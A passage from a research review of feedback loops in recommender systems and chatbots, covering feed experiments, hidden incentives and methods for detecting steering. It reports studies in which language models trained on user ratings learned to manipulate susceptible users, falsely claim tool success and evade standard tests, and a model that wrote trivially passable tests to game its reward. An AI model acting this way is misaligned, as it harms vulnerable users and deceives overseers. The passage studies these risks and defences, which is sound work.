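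Feedback loops also distort tests of new recommenders, as Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) point out in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. If the test data come from a platform that used one method, similar methods will seem to predict users' choices better than they really do. Many researchers use data from MovieLens, a film website that recommends by comparing users with one another, so their tests probably favour recommenders that do the same.

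A user who clicks on a recommended item might have found it without the recommendation. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of someone who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and clicks on a recommended hat, but might have searched for a hat anyway. By simple click counts, recommenders account for roughly 10–30% of a site's activity and revenue, which is likely an overestimate.

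### When interests drift without limit

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, ask when repeated exposure pushes a person's interests to extremes. They write μ_t for a user's interest in an item at time t, where a large positive number means strong interest and a large negative one means strong dislike. In their simulations, the user clicks on a displayed item with probability

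p = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ_t)).

A click raises the user's interest by δ, and ignoring the item lowers it by δ. If p is the probability of a click, interest changes by an average of δ(2p − 1) each time the item appears. With δ = 0.01 and an interest of 1, the user clicks 73% of the time and interest rises by an average of about 0.005 per display. With an interest of −1, interest falls by the same amount. Small initial leanings therefore tend to grow. Once interest passes 5, the user clicks more than 99% of the time, so further growth barely changes their behaviour.

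Jiang and colleagues call interest strongly degenerate if |μ_t − μ_0| tends to infinity. They prove that this happens with probability 1 if the system keeps showing the item forever and, apart from some mild technical conditions, two things hold:

- No single display changes interest by more than some fixed amount.
- When interest is high enough, it rises on average by more than some ε > 0 per display, and when it is low enough, it falls by more than ε.

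They also prove that interest is weakly degenerate, meaning it eventually exceeds any limit but may come back in between, if high interest can sometimes rise and low interest can sometimes fall. This includes interest that nearly always returns to normal, because even a very unlikely run of increases will happen eventually if the process never ends. We can therefore learn little about real users from the weak result. The strong result matters more, but it assumes that exposure strengthens a person's existing leaning. If people get bored instead, their interest can settle down.

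In their simulations, Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 for each of 100 items. Interest must diverge only for the roughly half of items with a positive δ, although they state that it must diverge for every item. When δ is negative, a click lowers interest, which pulls it back towards zero.

One experiment compared five recommenders, each of which showed five items at a time for 5,000 steps. One chose at random, and two used standard methods that mix known favourites with less familiar items. The fourth was given the user's exact interests, and the fifth was given which items changed those interests fastest. All except the random one soon showed only the five most self-reinforcing items. Interests drifted slowest with random recommendations and fastest with the two recommenders that had perfect information, so better predictions sped up the drift.

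### More similar behaviour without better recommendations

Behaviour can also narrow when nobody's tastes change. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users who each placed a fixed value on every item. In every round, ten new items appeared and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users knew most of what an item was worth to them, but they favoured items near the top of the recommended list.

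The researchers tested four common ways of recommending items: by popularity, by similarity to a user's past choices, by friends' choices, and by a statistical model of everyone's choices. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal recommender based on each item's true value to each user. They measured how alike two users' choices had become by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. If two people have each watched ten films and five are the same, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

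When the researchers trained each recommender only once, overlap between similar users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. When they retrained it in each of 90 rounds, all four common methods pushed overlap above the ideal level, and it kept rising without a matching gain in value. The users who got the least value were generally those whose choices had moved closest to their nearest match's. People with unusual tastes may lose the most, because the recommender treats them as more typical than they are.

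These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. The simulated users had to choose something in every round, even though real people can close the app when nothing appeals to them. On the other hand, Chaney and colleagues expect that the losses would be larger if the simulation accounted for people valuing variety.

A platform's log could look much the same in both simulations, with users clicking on a narrowing range of items. Users' interests have changed in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, but only their choices have changed in Chaney and colleagues', so telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the log.

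### Bots that copy real viewers

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested critics' long-held suspicion that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos. The study used automated accounts (bots) that copied 125 real viewing histories, 93 of them from people who watched far-right news videos. For each history, four bots watched the first 60 videos. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three chose only from YouTube's recommendations.

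On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right viewer's history to a moderate one's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 moderate videos, but a few were still on the homepage after 90.

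The study by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not push people further than they were already going. It is weaker evidence about how their preferences formed. It treats a person's next 60 videos as a sign of their preferences, but the person may have found some of those videos through recommendations, and earlier recommendations may have helped form those preferences. The study also used bots, which have no opinions to change. The researchers note that YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019, so the results do not apply to complaints from before then.

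### Experiments on people's feeds

Four experiments changed what real people saw on social media. Two ran on Meta's platforms during the 2020 US election, in collaboration with the company, and are reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) and *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). The other two ran on X without the company's involvement and are reported in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) and *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026).

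| Study | People and duration | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram users, 3 months | Newest posts first instead of the algorithm's choice | None detected |
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 Facebook users, 3 months | Like-minded sources cut from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | None detected on eight measures |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, 7 days | Hostile partisan posts moved down or up | 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party, out of 100 |
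| Gauthier and colleagues | 1,206 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on for about half | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 3,759 X users, 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off for about half | None detected |

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned users to keep their usual setting or switch to the other. The algorithmic feed showed more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations than the chronological feed did. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one.

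The people who switched to the algorithm also changed whom they followed. By the end, 11.7% of them followed at least one conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among the smaller number of people who agreed to record their feeds, the chronological feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for those who had used the algorithm than for those who had not.

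This comes close to a complete feedback loop. The algorithm showed people certain accounts, they followed some of them, and those accounts would keep appearing even with the algorithm off. The list of followed accounts stored the effect, so no retraining was needed. The researchers never turned the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so how long the change in opinion lasts is still unknown.

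### Why the results disagree

Gauthier and colleagues argue that persistence could explain why switching off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had no visible effect on attitudes. Most users had spent years with the algorithm and already followed the accounts it promoted. Researchers can measure what the algorithm adds to an established feed by removing it for three months, but to see what changes it can start, they need to introduce it to new users. The comparison is imperfect because people on X's chronological feed had chosen that setting and may react differently. The difference remained after adjusting for age, education and similar traits.

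The effect sizes also conflict less than they seem to. The Facebook study by Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, about the size of the shift that Gauthier and colleagues found, but it could have missed a slightly smaller effect.

Users also counteract changes to their feeds. Participants in Nyhan and colleagues' experiment saw fewer posts from like-minded sources but were more likely to engage with each one they saw. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, in which people's own choices contributed more to echo chambers than the algorithm did. On X, the algorithm influenced opinions partly through users' choices about whom to follow, which makes it hard to divide responsibility between the algorithm and users.

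Some feedback loops work through other people. If a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and even people with a chronological feed will see them. An experiment that changes the feeds of a few thousand users misses this effect because both of the groups it compares read those posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this criticism of Guess and colleagues' study. It also reports that people felt worse about their political opponents after reading tweets selected by Twitter's algorithm than after reading tweets from a chronological feed, but it measured these feelings right after each tweet.

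Researchers can model a change that affects everyone, but they have to assume how people will behave. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a chronological feed would reduce engagement on average and spread it more evenly among the accounts people already follow. Users in the model see only accounts they have already reposted, so the estimate leaves out the new follows that mattered in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment.

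The studies also measure different things. Gauthier and colleagues found changes in views on inflation, immigration, the Trump investigations and the war in Ukraine, but none in party loyalty or hostility towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues did change that hostility within a week. They targeted it directly by cutting one group's exposure to hostile partisan posts by 91%, whereas switching X's algorithm on or off changes many kinds of post at once. Their result is fairly uncertain, since the true increase in warmth towards the other party could plausibly be from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

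None of these experiments tested the retraining step that drives Chaney and colleagues' simulation. A few thousand people's clicks barely affect a recommender that learns from hundreds of millions of users.

### Ways to weaken the loop

A platform can show some items at random, so that the log includes reactions to items the recommender would not have chosen. This reduces the number of clicks. If each of five displayed items has a 20% chance of a click, a page gets one click on average. Replacing one of them with a random item that has a 5% chance lowers the average to 0.85.

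When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the recommender that knew users' interests exactly, interests drifted faster, because the noise helped it find items that reinforced themselves more quickly. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift, but adding new items worked better. When the catalogue gained five items at every step, as many as each page displayed, drift stopped with the random recommender and with both standard methods, which kept recommending unfamiliar items. It continued with the two perfectly informed recommenders, which kept recommending the same favourites.

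Platforms can also correct the log for exposure with the kind of weighting described earlier for chat logs. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make recommendations more valuable and users' choices less alike. They advise platforms to record which recommender was running when each click occurred, since later corrections depend on that record.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to forecast changes in users before deployment. They train a model on past interactions to predict how preferences would evolve under a new recommender. They then compare the forecast with "safe shifts", such as the preferences a user started with or those they would develop with a random feed. If x_t is the item the user chooses at time t, u_t their preferences under the new recommender and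 v_t their preferences under the safe alternative, the distance between the two is

D = Σ E[ x_t · u_t − x_t · v_t ].

Each product measures how engaging the item is to someone with those preferences. D is therefore large when the recommender's choices match the user's current preferences but not the ones they would otherwise have had. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement measured against the user's current, initial and random-feed preferences, weighted equally.

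| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Maximises long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Maximises the long-term sum | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The high sum in the last row is unsurprising, because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise it. The drop in engagement is more informative, at about 30% compared with the second row. Carroll and colleagues call this a slight loss, but a company might disagree. The method still worked, scoring 15.52, when they trained the recommender on forecasts of user behaviour instead of on the simulated users.

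These results come from a simulation that the researchers designed to reward changing users' preferences. Real preferences are harder to observe, and a random feed only roughly approximates having no recommender, because it also influences people.

Of these remedies, only Piccardi and colleagues' reranking has evidence from real users. They found no significant loss of engagement when they moved hostile posts down, but reposts and likes were somewhat lower, so the study may have been too small to detect a real loss.

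### How far the lessons carry over to language models

A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so a platform can list the items it didn't show and record how likely each item was to appear. No such list exists for a language model, because it composes its answers. But chatbot users can ask for something they haven't been shown, such as a shorter answer, while someone scrolling through a feed is mostly limited to what appears. A chatbot's search tool is the closest match to a recommender because it also picks from existing items.

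Recommenders also tailor their choices to each person, whereas companies mostly train language models to suit all users collectively, as Qiu and colleagues point out. The runaway interests that Jiang and colleagues describe develop in one person at a time. A chatbot could produce something similar through persistent memory, which stores the effects of earlier sessions without retraining, as the list of followed accounts does on X. Retraining one shared model on everyone's conversations is more like Chaney and colleagues' simulation, where the main risk is that people with unusual needs get answers designed for others. Qiu and colleagues doubt that personalising language models would solve this, because it would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

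Many recommenders learn from new clicks within hours, while a chatbot model's successor usually takes months to arrive. This difference matters because in Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a single round of training had only a slight, temporary effect, and repeated rounds produced the lasting one. At one new model every six months, a chatbot would take 45 years to complete the 90 rounds they simulated. Cursor's Tab, which can retrain every two hours, could complete them in about a week.

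## Whether a learning system comes to exploit the loop

A recommender can narrow what people watch even if its training doesn't reward this. The risk is greater when training does reward it, because more training then makes the system better at changing its users.

### When training rewards the change

Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for changes in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. Such shift is sometimes desirable. For example, a working collision alarm changes its own input data by reducing crashes. The problem arises when a system can raise its score by changing its inputs in ways its designers did not intend. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks could raise its score by learning its readers' tastes, but also by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

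Krueger and colleagues distinguish three stages:

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the system's score.
- It is revealed if the learning method would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training.
- It is pursued if the trained system actually behaves that way.

An incentive that is present but not revealed is hidden. The incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are easier to predict than others. A method that scores each recommendation only on the next click does not reveal this incentive, because readers leave later. A method that compares whole recommenders after several weeks could reveal it, though the recommenders might still fail to learn which articles drive people away.

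### Two tests for hidden incentives

In the prediction test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, which both have mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1, and the variance of y₁ is s·σ². The learner's guess for y₂, written ŷ₂, sets the next value of s, which is 0 if ŷ₂ is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

The best guess for the current step is zero for both numbers. If σ² = 1, a learner that always guesses zero has an expected squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. Guessing just above 0.5 for y₂ raises the error on that number to 1.25, but it makes the next y₁ perfectly predictable, so the long-run total falls to 1.25 per step. The designers want the learner to guess zero, and it fails the test to the extent that it guesses above 0.5.

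The other test is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. The table gives the agent's reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent on immediate reward only, so it should defect. Cooperation is a failure here because the agent is giving up immediate reward to improve its later situation.

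Plain learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which trains many copies of a learner side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Failures were most common with large populations and short intervals. The scoring method had not changed, so the extra round of selection was enough to reveal the incentive.

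Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection after several steps favours copies whose earlier moves improved their current situation. They suggest that selection after every step can have a similar effect, because a copy that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so tends to have a higher reward than one that usually defects.

A correlation of this kind can also mislead Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward of each action. In the main results that Krueger and colleagues show, it failed in three of five runs, where it cooperated 80–90% of the time. It failed in ten of all 30 runs. However, the agent always learned to defect unless the researchers gave it an unusual start, with an invented memory of defecting with a bad result and its previous move set to "cooperate". The Q-learning result is therefore much weaker evidence than the result for population-based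 training.

### A toy news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked their recommendations visited more often. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time to predict clicks, both with and without selecting the most accurate ones every ten steps.

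Selection raised accuracy faster but produced larger changes in readers' interests and in who visited the site. At equal accuracy, it caused more shift than training without selection when accuracy was above 60%, and less when accuracy was below that. Krueger and colleagues infer that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive, so a weak system could pass a test that its stronger successor would fail.

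Some shift occurs in the simulation whatever the recommender does, so the experiment shows only that selection can add to it. The pattern also depended on the mix of readers changing faster than each reader's interests.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive with context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner accepts a worse score, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next, so selection no longer favours accepting it. Context swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level of plain learners. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

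Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the shift in the news simulation. The copies of the site start with the same readers, but readers' tastes then diverge between copies, so the best recommendations differ too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) repeated the experiment with 100 random starting points in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. Swapping slowed learning at first, which reduced the drift in readers' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted further than they did without swapping.

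### Language models that learn whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and the researchers then trained it with KTO on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

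| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Wants support for a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks, so that more users do it |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

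The original model rarely behaved this way except in some of the advice conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The advice setting comes closest to auto-induced shift because training rewarded the model for changing what users did. Simulated users who took the harmful action had a good experience and rated the model's later replies more highly. In the therapy and politics settings, the model could earn high ratings just by approving of what users already wanted or believed.

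Williams and colleagues then varied the share of therapy users who would reward harmful replies. Even when only 2% would, the model learned to encourage harm among those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished them using a memory of each user's character, which was included in its input. In one example, a man described as "independent" got sensible help with his temper, while an otherwise identical man described as "gullible" got a reply blaming his staff and family. In further tests, where half the users were susceptible, the model also learned to use subtler cues, though sometimes less accurately.

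Targeting makes the problem hard to find. If a model misbehaves with 2% of users, a check of 50 randomly chosen users will miss all of them about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original.

The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data, but it improved scores on standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned to discourage bookings instead. For example, it told someone considering a film festival that reading subtitles could be tiring.

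A serious objection is that language models played all the users, and some were prompted to reward harmful replies. The experiment therefore shows what training can do with such users, but not how many real people behave like them. Williams and colleagues answer that a very small minority of such users is enough. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which models learned to mislead real human evaluators, with less at stake. Their answer is reasonable, but at a real company the effect would also require enough ratings from the susceptible minority, some cue that identifies them, and a training method that gives ratings a lot of weight.

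### What real users' feedback rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta on users' heart reactions, which about 0.1% of its replies received. A separate model learned to predict which replies would get a heart. They added this model's score, with different weights, to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

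| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

People often leave a heart when they finish a chat, and in the training data, replies with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version of the chatbot trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye to people who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. These results are clear evidence that a model trained on real feedback can exploit a superficial pattern. Han and colleagues did not test whether the model targeted vulnerable people, though heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where targeting would be most worrying.

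In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful incentives in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude. They flagged conversations that could distort users' beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that should reflect their own values. For all three kinds, the share of thumbs-up ratings was above average. Real ratings therefore probably do create this incentive, although each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different reply.

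Sharma and colleagues found less evidence that training would reveal the incentive. They used a reward model designed to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 artificial prompts. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as answers picked at random.

Users' regret can also weaken the incentive, but only if they notice the harm. Ratings were well below average in conversations where users had apparently acted on Claude's words or adopted its judgements against their own values, and many of these conversations included signs of regret. Ratings were above average in conversations where users had apparently come to believe something false.

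*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues that real feedback can reduce this kind of exploitation. The report describes a deployed video recommender that its developers first trained with a reward model. The recommender could exploit the reward model by finding videos that it overrated. Training directly on users' reactions removes that particular weakness. In a live test, training on reactions raised watch time by 0.61%, compared with 0.54% for training with the reward model. But the reactions included how long people watched, so higher watch time cannot show that the recommender served them better.

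Jackson and colleagues make a similar case for Cursor's Composer. They report that it usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect future agents to work longer before a user responds, so that each reaction covers a complete result. That should make the feedback more informative, but it would also give training credit for longer chains of actions, including any that influence the user along the way.

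### Objectives that remove the incentive

One approach is to shorten the period over which training gives credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses actions to maximise

r_t + γ · r_{t+1} + γ² · r_{t+2} + …,

where r_t is the reward at time t and γ sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, and an action gains nothing from changing later inputs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, add an overseer's judgement of whether each action looks useful for the future. The overseer must not base this judgement on what the action actually led to.

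*MONA* evaluated its method on a Gemini model that wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Part of the model's reward depended on how many of its own tests the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests that even a bad program could pass. With the paper's method, the program's score no longer affected how the model learned to write tests. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

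A short horizon cannot stop exploitation that takes only one step, such as a flattering reply that immediately earns a thumbs-up. In another *MONA* experiment, exploitation also returned when the researchers based approval on what happened after the action. Krueger and colleagues' tests show that selection between learners can reveal long-term incentives even when each learner is trained with γ = 0.

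In 2017, Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed scoring a prediction only when nobody reads it, so that the system gains nothing by influencing its readers. The software hides some predictions at random and later compares them with what happened. But the system then learns to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, so a traffic forecast trained this way could be wrong as soon as drivers read it. The method also can't be used with chatbot ratings, since nobody can rate an answer they haven't read.

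Path-specific objectives give a system credit for only some effects of its actions. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt apply them to "delicate state", their term for state that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for, such as a person's preferences. Training scores each action as if it had not affected the delicate state.

Suppose a reader has a 50% chance of clicking on article A both today and tomorrow. Article B has a 40% chance today, but being shown it today raises the chance to 80% tomorrow. Over two days, A gets 1.0 expected clicks and B gets 1.2, so ordinary training favours B. If training instead holds the reader's preferences at today's level, B gets only 0.8 expected clicks, so training favours A.

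In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, this approach reduced the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained because readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests. The approach is therefore safe only if the system's ordinary behaviour has harmless side effects. It also requires an estimate of how people's preferences would have developed otherwise, which experiments alone cannot provide more than one step ahead.

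Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considers an AI adviser that predicts the outcome of each action a person could take. Suppose one action has a 50% chance of a good outcome and another has a 25% chance. A common scoring rule gives the adviser the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened. If the adviser is honest, the person takes the better action and the adviser's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely puts the better action's chance at 20%, the person takes the other action. The adviser's expected score then rises to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56, because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

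Hudson's solution is to use at least two advisers and subtract the others' average score from each adviser's own. Steering the person towards a more predictable action then helps every adviser equally, so the gain cancels out. Hudson proves that with suitable rules for combining the predictions, the person takes the action they would prefer if they knew the true probabilities. The proof assumes that all the advisers know these probabilities. In a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, the method also worked when the advisers' predictions differed slightly. The method suits forecasts about a known list of choices better than open-ended conversation, where there may be no outcome to score.

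### Frozen models and the choice between versions

A frozen model gains no new incentive from deployment, because its weights do not change when users praise it or leave. But it keeps the habits it learned in training, so a model that learned to flatter users can keep flattering them for as long as people use it. Hudson also notes that a model could learn during training to search for the answer with the best expected score. If it had learned only from historical data, it might then steer events once its predictions could influence them. Memory is another exception, because an agent can use it to repeat whatever earned good ratings before.

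Choosing between frozen versions can also act as learning. Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot for a month. One answers questions completely, while the other tends to leave out a detail, so people send it 10% more messages. If the company releases the version that gets more messages and builds the next candidates from it, the company is selecting for the omission, even though nobody trained either version to increase use. This is similar to population-based training, with the company as the outer learner.

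Companies already have the tools for such selection. Han and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between their model's predictions and the actual change in heart reactions across ten versions of Meta's chatbot. They suggest blocking releases predicted to get fewer hearts, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. OpenAI's trial of the flattering GPT-4o update shows that selecting for user approval can lead a company to choose the wrong version.

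The pressure from such choices may be weak. In Krueger and colleagues' tests, selection caused frequent failures only with many learners and short intervals, whereas a company might compare only a few versions every few months. But Meta's live test assigned each user to one version, so a version could get credit for habits it had created in its users earlier in the trial. Assigning a random version to each conversation would work like context swapping, because any version could benefit from those habits. However, it would hide real long-term benefits, such as people learning from one version to ask better questions.

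## How a company can test whether a channel is steering its model

A company can inspect its model's weights, its stored conversations and its search index, and it can change what users receive. It still has to determine whether different answers from the model would have changed later inputs or the model's later behaviour.

Suppose flattering replies rise from 10% to 16% of a chatbot's answers in six months. An engineer may have changed the system prompt, users may be asking for different things, or stored memories may be making the model more likely to flatter. The company can first run easy tests to rule out simple explanations, then run experiments that can establish a cause.

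### A fixed panel of prompts

A prompt panel is a fixed set of prompts that the company sends to its model every day, with memory and search switched off. If the panel's flattery rate stays at 10% while the rate in conversations with users rises to 16%, a change in the model's inputs probably caused the rise.

This check is useful because a company can alter its model's behaviour without retraining it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists as examples changes to system prompts and quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 model services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. These remain unconfirmed because two of the providers would not share details.

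Small panels give noisy results. With 500 prompts and a true flattery rate of 10%, the results on two days can differ by nearly 4 percentage points by chance. *Log Probability Tracking* reduces this noise by comparing the probabilities a model gives to a single next token instead of comparing finished answers. *You've Changed* (2025) collects large samples of text at different times and tests whether they come from the same distribution. Frequent testing also produces false alarms, and a daily test with a 1% false alarm rate will raise three or four a year.

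Steady results on the panel also don't rule out steering, because the panel covers only certain prompts, and feedback through memory or retrieval can't appear while both are off. A second panel with search switched on would help show when the retrieved documents changed.

### Reweighting to the old mix of queries

The next test asks what the flattery rate would be if people still made the same kinds of request as before. Let q₀(x) be the old share of requests of kind x, and a_t(x) the current flattery rate for that kind. The reweighted rate is

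Σ q₀(x) · a_t(x).

Six months ago, a third of the queries asked for advice and the rest were about coding. The model flattered users in 20% of its replies to advice requests and 5% of its replies to coding requests, or 10% of replies overall. Advice requests now make up 60% of queries. If the rate for each type of request stayed the same, this shift alone would raise the overall rate to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%.

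| | Flattery, advice | Flattery, coding | Advice share | Flattery overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | 20% | 5% | 1/3 | 10% |
| Now | 22% | 7% | 60% | 16% |
| Now, reweighted to the old mix | 22% | 7% | 1/3 | 12% |
| Now, replayed without memory | 20% | 5% | 60% | 14% |

Reweighting therefore removes 4 of the 6 points. The remaining 2 come from higher flattery within each kind of request.

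Two categories are too coarse for real use, because the mix can also shift within each one. A company can avoid fixed categories by training a classifier to tell old queries from new ones. If the training data has equal numbers of each, and the classifier gives a query a probability c of being old, the query gets a weight of c/(1 − c). For example, a query with c = 25% gets a weight of 1/3.

As with weighted chat logs, a few very large weights can dominate the result, and weighting can't help with requests that nobody made before. An overall measure of distance between old and new prompts is not a substitute for weighting, because Seegmiller and Preum found very different loss rates at similar distances.

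### Replay with one component changed

For replay, the company needs the full input behind each answer, including the memory entries and documents as they stood at the time. It runs these inputs through the same model with one component removed or replaced. In the example, replay without memory lowers flattery from 16% to 14%, which accounts for the 2 points that remained after reweighting.

The figures add up only because memory raises flattery by the same amount for both kinds of request. If memory raised flattery only for advice, from 20% to 23.3%, the total would still be 16%, and replay without memory would still remove 2 points, but reweighting would remove 4.9 points instead of 4. The two effects overlap because memory does more harm when more people ask for advice, and any way of dividing the overlap between them is arbitrary.

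To test retrieval, the company can replace the current documents with an older snapshot of the corpus. This removes recent news along with recent model-written pages, so the model's answer may change only because that news is missing. If the company can identify the pages that contain the model's own text, removing only those gives a cleaner comparison.

Replay is reliable for only one reply at a time, because the user's stored next message was a reaction to the original answer and no longer fits if the model gives a different one. Replay also cannot show whether people would have returned the next day or asked other questions after a different answer. It measures how the current inputs affect the model, but not how the model's past answers produced those inputs.

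### Comparison around a version switch

The example still doesn't show why advice grew from a third of queries to 60%. Flattery may have attracted people who wanted it, or the company may have advertised the chatbot as a life coach.

If the company replaced its model on a known date, it can compare users' queries from before and after. It should focus on queries because the answers will differ anyway. As in the analysis of WildChat's version switches, a sudden change is the most informative, especially if the company didn't announce the replacement.

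A company can also check when advice requests rise within each user's history. A user's first message after an unannounced switch cannot be a reaction to the new version. If advice requests jump in those first messages, something else probably caused the jump. If they rise only after users have read some of the new version's answers, feedback becomes more plausible.

A new version usually differs from the old one in many ways, so even a convincing result may not show which difference mattered. A short test also misses slow changes, such as people recommending the chatbot to friends.

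### Randomised holdouts

Only an experiment that varies what users are exposed to can settle why the mix changed. Suppose that, when the rise began, the company had given a random 5% of its users a version that flatters less. Six months later, advice makes up 52% of that group's queries and 60% of everyone else's. Flattery would account for 8 points of the roughly 27-point increase in the advice share, at least among those users.

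The company has to keep track of everyone it assigned, including people who stopped using the chatbot. The franker version's answers can lower its advice share by causing advice-seekers to leave (a composition effect) or by causing those who stay to ask about other things (an adaptation effect).

Holdouts can also test other routes. Switching off memory for randomly chosen users shows what memory does over many sessions, which replay cannot show. Keeping randomly chosen documents out of the search index shows how much they influence answers. But a user holdout misses any effect that reaches both groups, such as a friend's recommendation or a web page that quotes the flattering version.

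### When both groups share the same data

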